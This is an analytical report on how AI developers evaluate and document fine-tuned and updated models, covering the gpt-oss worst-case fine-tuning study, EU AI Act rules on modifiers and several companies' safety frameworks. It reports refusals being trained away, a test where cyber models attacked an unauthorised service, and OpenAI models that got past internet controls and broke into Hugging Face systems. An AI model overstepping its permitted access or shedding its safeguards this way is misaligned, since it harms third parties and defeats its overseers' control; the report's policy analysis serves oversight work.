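A provider can switch off a bad fine-tuned variant that it hosts. OpenAI gave up that option in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a proper assessment of such a release should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

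*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the worst harm an attacker could do with an open-weight model. Other developers had typically reported how often the released version of an open model refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after training the refusals away. The OpenAI team therefore took the role of an attacker, assumed to have technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

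The team further trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning. One round of training removed nearly all its refusals of unsafe requests while preserving its general abilities. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

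The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The company had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. For biology, the team also compared against three open-weight models from other developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and, where possible, human experts' scores.

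The biology training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored about zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the retrained model exceeded the expert score of about 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology benchmarks, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

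The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and trouble with tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

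OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High in either field. This was much better evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate would have been, but it had weaknesses.

The study measured the worst outcome this team could produce in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues say that their datasets were small and their tools basic, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Harnesses have improved since, and a better one can greatly change a score, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if someone finds a more effective method next year.

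Another objection is that the team did not retrain the rival models, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it probably doesn't weaken the conclusion, because stronger rivals would make gpt-oss look like an even smaller addition to what attackers already had.

Relying on added risk is more troubling. If ten successive open models each scored 3 points higher than the last, each release would look minor, but the total gain would be 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. They expect even small open models to reach High eventually if progress continues at a similar pace, and say safe release will then probably need new methods, such as weights that resist harmful retraining. Filtering the training data may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology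 data for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

OpenAI, which had an interest in releasing the model, also designed the study, did most of the testing and judged the result. The study covered only deliberate misuse in two fields, so a hospital that fine-tunes gpt-oss to summarise patient notes cannot learn from it whether its own version still gives safe advice.

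### How OpenAI documents its own variants

When OpenAI fine-tunes a model itself, it has the weights and the tests, and it can withdraw the resulting model. Its documents therefore show how much new evidence a developer in that position thinks a fine-tuned variant needs.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology, which OpenAI offers to approved research organisations. The card includes new biology results, and OpenAI treats the model as High for biological and chemical risk, but below Critical, the top level. OpenAI left out results for other fields because the model's abilities there are comparable to GPT-5.5's. For AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of AI itself), OpenAI relied on its assessment of GPT-5.5 because the extra biology data was unrelated.

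This shortcut seems reasonable for capabilities. Extra biology data is unlikely to teach a model to do AI research, and in the gpt-oss study even training aimed directly at hacking added little. The shortcut is harder to justify for behaviour, because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and a change in what a model is willing to do can spread beyond the subject of the training. OpenAI writes that the model still refuses malicious biology requests and inherits GPT-5.5's safeguards on hacking, but the card gives no refusal rates.

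OpenAI also changed the safeguards around the model. It vets each organisation, monitors use and can revoke access, but it does not automatically block unsafe answers in real time, which it does for its more widely available models. Much of the case for safety therefore depends on how well OpenAI chooses and monitors its customers, which a benchmark cannot measure.

For the next version, OpenAI published a shorter kind of document, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on 30 October. It has separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It keeps four of the six biological risk tests that OpenAI used for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and replaces the other two with four new ones, so readers can compare only some of the results across the two versions.

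OpenAI's cybersecurity models change the balance between ability and refusal much more openly. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August for approved security professionals. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.6 Sol to perform better on certain specialised tasks and refuse less. It completed 95.0% of an internal set of advanced hacking requests, compared with 1.5% for Sol. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and OpenAI thinks this was because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

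OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch and rated it High but not Critical, the same rating as Sol. It planned to publish the system card, with further evaluations, "at a later date", so the first customers had to rely on OpenAI's conclusion and a handful of results.

OpenAI documented the successor better. Its 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, linked to a system card from the start, and its *Deployment safety* page lists this as a full card. The model, a version of GPT-6 Astra, is also more dangerous, and OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

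One of the new results comes from a test that gave the model a chance to exploit a service its user had not authorised it to attack. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 94.49%. This is about one violation in 1,400 runs for the new model and one in 18 for the old. OpenAI's August announcement gave no such figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber, perhaps because the test did not exist yet. The figure would have been useful to a company deciding in August whether to give that model access to a live network.

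### Who is legally responsible for a fine-tuned model

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market is its "provider" and must document it. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on who counts as the provider after someone changes a model.

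Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says that fine-tuning by the original developer is part of the model's lifecycle and never legally creates a new model, however much compute it takes. So OpenAI could not escape its duties as a provider by presenting GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as a separate product.

Other companies become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Freshfields explains that if the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one without.

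A modifier that crosses the threshold has to provide documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy, but only for its own modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both the modifier and the original provider may have to comply.

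Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that the threshold for a modifier to count as a provider is 10²⁵. A bank that fine-tunes the model with 0.1% of the original compute uses 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than 300 times below the threshold. This would still be a very large fine-tune. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, by a common rule of thumb, so a model with 100 billion weights would be trained on about 50 billion tokens. Ten short examples like those that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals might come to 15,000 tokens after a few repetitions. Training on them would take about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or roughly a billionth of the threshold. Either variant could behave quite differently from the original without making the bank a provider.

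Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes an earlier, much stricter draft of the guidelines, which set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The bank's large fine-tune would have exceeded that threshold tenfold, but fine-tuning on the ten examples would still have used hundreds of thousands of times less compute than the threshold.

The main argument for a compute threshold is certainty. A company can estimate the compute before it starts and know whether the duties will apply, but it can't know in advance how the model's behaviour will change. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said that legal certainty would help companies "from start-ups to major developers" to innovate (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*). Small firms would struggle most with a rule based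 on changes in behaviour. A ten-person company that adapts a model for dentists can't reasonably be expected to assess whether it helps with biological weapons. The gpt-oss results also give the threshold some technical support, since they suggest that modest extra training often adds little capability to a model that has already been trained extensively.

The objection to a compute threshold is that the amount of compute used to modify a model is a very poor indicator of whether it has lost safeguards or behaves differently. If a modification falls below the threshold, these rules do not require the modifier to test or document the new version, and the original provider tested a different set of weights. Other laws may still apply to the product the modifier sells.

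The legal test is whether the model has changed significantly, and compute is only an indicator, so the European Commission could in theory treat a small but dangerous fine-tune as significant. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Most companies will reasonably conclude that they won't become providers if they stay below that threshold.

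A compute threshold is a sensible way to decide who should carry a provider's full duties, but it is a poor guide to which variants need new tests. The EU could keep the threshold and add a lighter duty for anyone who offers a fine-tuned model to the public, such as running a standard set of refusal tests and publishing the results. Qi and colleagues used only 330 questions and an automatic grader, so even a small firm could run a similar test. It would miss hidden triggers and many rare failures, but it would probably catch the tutor that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

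## Do developers' testing plans cover updates and models already in use?

Most companies that fine-tune a model stay far below the EU's compute threshold, so the decision to re-test a deployed model usually falls to its original developer. The developer's safety framework is the closest thing to a public promise about when it will re-test. Its coverage depends on what triggers a new evaluation, which earlier model the developer compares the new version with, whether it reviews models in use on a schedule, and who decides.

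These frameworks cover only severe risks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and OpenAI's main framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have breached either plan, nor would a change in how a model rates start-up founders. The clauses matter for updates that, for example, make a model noticeably better at breaking into networks.

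### Anthropic: from numerical triggers to scheduled reports

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July and includes a changelog going back to the first version.

Early versions of Anthropic's policy set numerical thresholds for when to reassess a model. From October 2024, the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months (previously three) of accumulated post-training improvements. Version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, kept both thresholds.

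Under those rules, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so the gains from small updates added up. If each of four successive versions had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step would come close to the fourfold trigger. But the fourth version would have about five times the effective compute of the last assessed model (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), so it would need a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic had compared each version only with its predecessor, steps of this size would never have reached the trigger.

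The time limit caught improvements that a compute measure can miss, such as better fine-tuning or prompting. But Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The company said the delay allowed its teams to improve their elicitation, and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

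That is a fair argument for a longer interval, since a test that fails to draw out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. But a specific deadline is also useful. Because the policy set one, Anthropic could tell that it was three days late and had to explain the delay.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all models publicly deployed on a chosen "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Each report also covers models that only Anthropic's staff can use, if the company has determined that they could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report.

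Anthropic's report has to cover all its publicly deployed models, including an old, cheap model that only a few customers still rely on. For each model, Anthropic has to give its evaluations of capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in force and the remaining risk. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

However, the policy does not require new tests for each report. If a model has not changed, Anthropic could apparently include it in three successive reports using the same test results. Reusing results saves effort, but they become less informative as outsiders build better harnesses. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, which might lead it to repeat some tests, but it decides whether to do so.

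### How long an update can wait

Suppose Anthropic chooses a coverage date of 1 January, updates a model on 2 January and publishes its Risk Report on 31 January. The report need not mention the update. The next one could appear as late as 31 July, 210 days (about seven months) after the update. If Anthropic published again after three months, the gap would be just under four months.

Up to a month of this comes from the coverage date, which version 3.4 introduced. Anthropic explained that it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, and that this was hard if its staff had to add very recent developments at short notice.

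The Risk Reports could leave out a short-lived version entirely. If Anthropic replaced the January update in mid-June and set the next coverage date at 1 July, the public would have used that version for more than five months, but it would not have been in use on either coverage date. The policy has a rule for looking back at decisions to deploy certain models internally between reports, but no equivalent rule for public models.

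Two other kinds of document could fill the gap. Anthropic publishes system cards with new models, and the policy mentions them but does not specify which updates need one or what it must contain. Anthropic must also publish an off-cycle analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.

The policy attaches no number to "significantly". Three features of the clause also limit what it can catch:

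- A small model can improve enormously without triggering an analysis, provided it remains weaker than the flagship.
- For public models, only capability counts. An update that left a model's skills unchanged but made it far more willing to help with a weapon would not meet the condition. The matching clause for internal models is wider, because it refers to the risks a model could pose.
- Any earlier public analysis counts towards the comparison, including one in a system card. A series of modest updates, each with its own brief analysis, might therefore never include one that is significantly more capable than the last.

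The scheduled reports reduce all three problems because they cover public models of any size, but they come later. A few months' delay hardly matters for a model that customers use to write marketing copy, but it matters more for one close to a dangerous threshold, because seven months is a long time at the current pace of progress.

Changes to safeguards follow a looser rule. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either follow that description or track noteworthy departures and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. If Anthropic relaxed a classifier in February, the public might not learn of it until summer. Even so, many plans require less than this for changes outside the weights.

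Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Both bodies must explicitly approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. The policy provides for outside review of a report's substance only in certain circumstances.

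### OpenAI: which updates count

OpenAI's main text is still the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the following month, OpenAI promised to revise the framework and described the need for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

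OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for documenting why a training run is safe enough to continue. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but no new Preparedness Framework.

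The 2025 text therefore still determines which updates OpenAI has to evaluate for severe risks. It applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds without an existing report on safeguards to deal with the risk. The examples it gives are:

- frontier models that OpenAI plans to release;
- agentic systems, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, if they substantially advance what the best systems can do;
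- significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as opening it to fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

The third example is valuable because it covers changes that don't alter the weights. If OpenAI gave an existing model a powerful new set of tools, it could not rely on the old evaluation just because the model was the same.

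The fourth clause is harder to apply. It covers an update only once OpenAI knows that the update has brought an unexpectedly large gain, and OpenAI can only learn this by testing the update. The word "unexpectedly" also seems to exclude updates that improve hacking by a large amount when the developers expected it. Such an update would presumably still deserve an evaluation, though the reason might have to come from another clause.

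Testing every update automatically would solve most of this problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the framework already has two kinds of evaluation, automated tests and the more detailed reviews that supplement them. OpenAI can run automated tests on many versions with little effort and save the detailed reviews for those that score high. The Decoder also noted reports at the time that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The shorter reviews may reflect better automation or less scrutiny, and outsiders can't tell which from the framework alone.

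### OpenAI's six-monthly review

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons.

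It adds two measures relevant to updates. Light-touch evaluation allows OpenAI to check a model between full assessments. OpenAI also reviews the safety report on each of its most capable models at least every six months to decide whether to update it. It must revise a report when further training changes the model's capabilities or when a new integration increases the risk.

The six-monthly rule has three exceptions, whose wording follows the EU's code of practice. OpenAI does not have to update a report if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will reach the market within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed.

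The exceptions are sensible, since there is little point in rewriting a report on a model that hasn't changed or that OpenAI is about to replace with a better one. But customers can keep using a model after a better one comes out. If OpenAI launched a flagship in January and a better model in June, the January model might no longer count among the company's most capable by July, when its first six-monthly review would be due. Customers could go on using it for another year. If OpenAI kept up that pace, few models would remain among its most capable long enough to receive a scheduled review.

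Smaller models may never fall under the six-monthly rule, even though the company's cheapest model could have more users than its flagship. Older models can also fall outside it. OpenAI was still serving the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2026, when far more capable models existed, and Facchini's repeated audit suggests that its answers had changed over the year. A scheduled review limited to the most capable models would not have detected this. Under Anthropic's policy, every Risk Report would include a model of the same age for as long as the public could use it.

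OpenAI could reply that attackers choose the strongest model they can get, so if the flagship is safe enough, a weaker model with the same safeguards very likely is too. This is a good reason to spend most of the testing budget on the most capable models, but it depends on the safeguards being the same. An older model may have been easier to jailbreak from the start, or may run behind different classifiers, and an attacker might then prefer it to a stronger model that refuses. Sending each older model a few hundred harmful requests twice a year would cost little and show whether it refuses less reliably than the flagship.

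### Who decides at OpenAI, and what happens after release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who judge whether an update needs further testing work for the company that wants to release it.

It is less clear who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation need not weaken testing, but the plan depends on someone having the time and authority to check whether an update is more capable than expected.

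OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current practice. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives a detailed account. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that examines both the model and its safeguards.

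The stages fit a new model well. An updated model presumably goes through them again, but by this account the reviews take place as a model moves towards release, and none is scheduled afterwards. After release, OpenAI relies more on monitoring. AI agents and human reviewers look for users who may be misusing a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, for attempts to copy the model through distillation, and for misbehaviour by the model. Unlike a filter that checks a single conversation, they can combine evidence from several user accounts.

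Monitoring can reveal problems that no tester thought of, and it covers the model as people use it. It works less well as a substitute for testing dangerous capabilities, because a developer may first learn of a new capability when somebody uses it. OpenAI also cannot monitor an open-weight model that runs on other people's machines.

OpenAI said in a post of 3 December that it uses fixed tests to compare successive generations of its models, find regressions and check whether its fixes have worked, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. The tests examine, for example, whether an agent acts without permission or hides obstacles from its user. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cover only known problems and that models can learn to recognise them, so it combines them with monitoring and with AI agents that search for new failures. The fixed tests would also be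 a useful baseline for incremental updates if OpenAI committed to running them on each one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind began with numerical triggers similar to Anthropic's. In 2024 it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, it relies on judgement instead. It assesses the first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. It stops when it retires the model or deploys a more capable one, so an older Gemini model, like an older OpenAI model, can go without further assessment while people are still using it.

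Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta starts from specific catastrophes and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a set of threat scenarios. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Because of the word "uniquely", the result depends on what other tools already exist. As rival models improve, a new version of Meta's model could become more dangerous in absolute terms and still add little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. The OpenAI study of gpt-oss had the same difficulty with judging a model by the risk it adds.

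xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 contains the most concrete pass marks. The company aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Thresholds like these suit incremental updates, because xAI could run the same test on every version and compare each result with a fixed number. The numbers themselves are lenient. A model that answered 4% of restricted queries would pass, and an attacker who could rephrase a request 50 times would have an 87% chance of at least one answer if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.96⁵⁰).

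Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 requires the company to check models within its scope for early signs of dangerous capabilities at least every six months, even if a model has not changed, to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. A model that shows such signs then gets a deeper assessment. Unlike a scheduled report, which may draw on existing results, this clause requires a fresh check.

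These four plans all date from 2025, and later revisions may have changed the clauses.

| Plan | What starts a new evaluation or analysis | Basis of comparison | Scheduled review of models in use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Last model to have a comprehensive assessment | Six-month trigger | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
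| Anthropic, v3.4 (July 2026) | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed publicly | Report on all public models every 3 to 6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust |
| OpenAI, frameworks of April 2025 and May 2026 | New frontier model, unexpectedly large gain, or major change in deployment | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards | Decision every six months on reports for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
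| Google DeepMind, third version (September 2025) | First release, then meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Earlier versions of the model | No fixed interval | Internal safety councils |
| Meta (2025) | Assessment before release | Whether the model uniquely enables a threat scenario | No fixed interval | A leadership team |
| xAI (August 2025) | Tests against set pass marks | The pass marks | No fixed interval | Company staff, with an owner for each main risk |
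| Microsoft (February 2025) | Tests during training and before deployment | Early signs of dangerous capabilities | Check at least every six months | Senior executives or their delegates |

Anthropic's schedule covers every public model but may rely on old tests, while Microsoft's requires new tests on a narrower group of advanced models. A plan that combined them would re-test the most advanced models twice a year and at least cover all the others.

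### What an outside score adds

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve developers' plans against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A plan that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

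Some of the criteria directly concern updates, including how often a company commits to repeating its evaluations and whether it explains how it accounts for improvements made after training. Others cover matters such as how much risk a company will tolerate and how it searches for unknown dangers. A plan could therefore have a low total score but a good rule on re-testing, or the reverse, and the median score does not measure the share of updates that developers test.

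The scores also measure what companies wrote down, so a developer could score well by making elaborate promises it ignores, or badly by testing every update without promising to. They don't cover newer documents such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, which did not exist when the study came out. The 52% figure is perhaps the most useful result, because it compares the companies with one another instead of with an ideal. It suggests that many could improve their plans a good deal by copying clauses that a competitor already accepts.

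### Why developers prefer flexible triggers

One reason is the number of updates. The Future Society's 143 changelog entries came from five developers over sixteen months, an average of nearly two a month for each. Some were trivial, but a full assessment can involve outside experts, specially trained versions of a model and weeks of work on elicitation, so no company could do one for every entry. Anthropic found that even a three-month cycle led its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

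Compute is also a poor guide to risk. Qi and colleagues needed only ten training examples to undo a model's refusals, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply with a different harness and no training at all. Neither change would have reached a trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute. Such a trigger could also force a developer to assess a larger model that was no better at anything dangerous. Anthropic once planned to keep a sixfold safety margin between its models and a dangerous threshold, but concluded that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict such margins with confidence.

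Fixed tests have a similar weakness. Anthropic's most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for its board to approve each one in advance, and the company argued that tests chosen long beforehand could miss new risks. Some benchmarks have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year, which gives this argument some support.

These are good reasons not to rely on a compute threshold alone, but much weaker reasons for having no number at all. A time limit does not depend on any theory about compute, and Anthropic thought six months was long enough to do the work properly. A rule that triggers a few simple automated tests on every update also does not oblige a company to run the more demanding ones. Those few tests need little compared with the resources developers already put into other precautions. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new monitoring of training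 and evaluation uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

A better trigger would combine the two approaches. The developer would run a short set of tests on each update and compare the results with those of the last fully evaluated version, so that small gains would add up, as they did under Anthropic's old rules. It would run a new full evaluation if the gain exceeded a published threshold or if six months had passed since the last one. Staff could order one earlier if something looked wrong.

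Outsiders can check a published limit more easily than a company's private judgement that an update is not "significantly" more capable, because that judgement gives them no number to dispute. Developers would object that a published limit encourages teams to stay just below it, and that models may recognise the tests. Both problems are real, and the second grows as models improve, but private judgement has them too.

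## Which updates were released without a full published evaluation?

When a developer decides that an update needs no new evaluation, outsiders usually see only that it didn't publish one. The developer may have run no tests on the new version, in which case nobody knows whether the update is safe. It may have run tests and kept the results private, so the model may be safe but nobody outside can check. Or it may have relied on published results for a different version, which is reasonable if the two versions are alike, but that similarity also needs evidence.

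A missing system card doesn't show which of these happened, so the cases below mostly cover what developers published and when. They come mainly from OpenAI, partly because it updates its models often and documents many of the updates.

### Two releases in spring 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. It told reporters that it had tested the model before release, that this version was experimental, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. By Google's account, the test results existed but were private while the public was already using the experimental version.

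OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and was still serving it in September 2026. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card. This makes some sense for catastrophic risks, because OpenAI released the more capable o3, with a system card, two days later. But system cards also cover things like refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, and a weaker model can do worse on those.

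OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. In May, it added the model to ChatGPT and included it on a new web page of safety scores. The scores show that OpenAI had tested the model by then, but not whether it had done so before the April release.

### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (11 December 2025) introduces GPT-5.2 and refers to two versions, Instant and Thinking. It does not mention GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released the same day. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI again released a Pro model, the much more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, without a system card, although GPT-5.4 Thinking had one. Parv Mahajan and a co-author criticised both releases in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026).

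After readers commented, the two critics added a correction saying that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025 and that a Pro model was probably not a separate model. One commenter thought the Pro model used the same weights as the Thinking version, with software that ran the model several times on a question and selected the best line of reasoning.

Extra computation of this kind can greatly increase a model's capability. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 40% of the time. Six independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). If the software picks a correct attempt in 80% of those cases, the user gets a correct answer about 76% of the time.

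The selection step probably matters most when users can't judge the answers themselves. A novice with six conflicting answers about virology may not know which to trust, so software that chooses well provides some of the expertise the novice lacks. A hacker with six ways to break into a test system needs that help less, because they can try each one.

The critics found their main evidence by accident, when they ran LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and used $6,000 of computing. On Fig-QA, the part about interpreting scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, at 78.3%. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026. The critics' best guess was that for about two months, the leading model on at least some dual-use biology tasks (those with both beneficial and harmful uses) had no published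 safety tests.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Mahajan and a co-author report "quite a high uplift" but give no score for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so readers can't tell how much the extra computation added. Making a pathogen also takes much more than reading a figure.

For GPT-5.4 Pro, the critics relied on the general benchmark results OpenAI had published. The model scored 83.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 89.3% on a test of web research, compared with Gemini's 85.9%. The two models practically tied on graduate-level science questions, and Gemini was slightly ahead on a very hard general exam taken without tools. The critics therefore expected GPT-5.4 Pro to lead on virology tests too, but they had not run any.

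They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers protected it too. But they complained that outside researchers could not see how much capability had grown.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the post or published a card for either Pro model since. It came closest to answering in its June 2025 notice for o3-pro, which referred users to the o3 card because both used the same underlying model. The commenter expanded on this reasoning by suggesting that if tests show a model is safe to release even when outsiders build their own software around it, they also cover any software OpenAI adds.

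That is a good argument if the original tests included many attempts and a good way of choosing between them. But OpenAI has not always relied on it. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 card, in a passage the critics quote, that it had also run its biology tests on the Pro setting because parallel computation can raise scores and the model was near the High threshold. It may have had a reason not to repeat this later. For example, once a model has the safeguards for High, a few extra points may not change any decision until it approaches Critical. OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism by explaining this in a sentence or publishing one biology score for each Pro model.

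The post's title claims more than its authors could know. They found no published safety tests and were willing to bet that OpenAI had run none as thorough as its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but they accepted that it may have done some internal testing.

### When the tested version of o1 was not the released one

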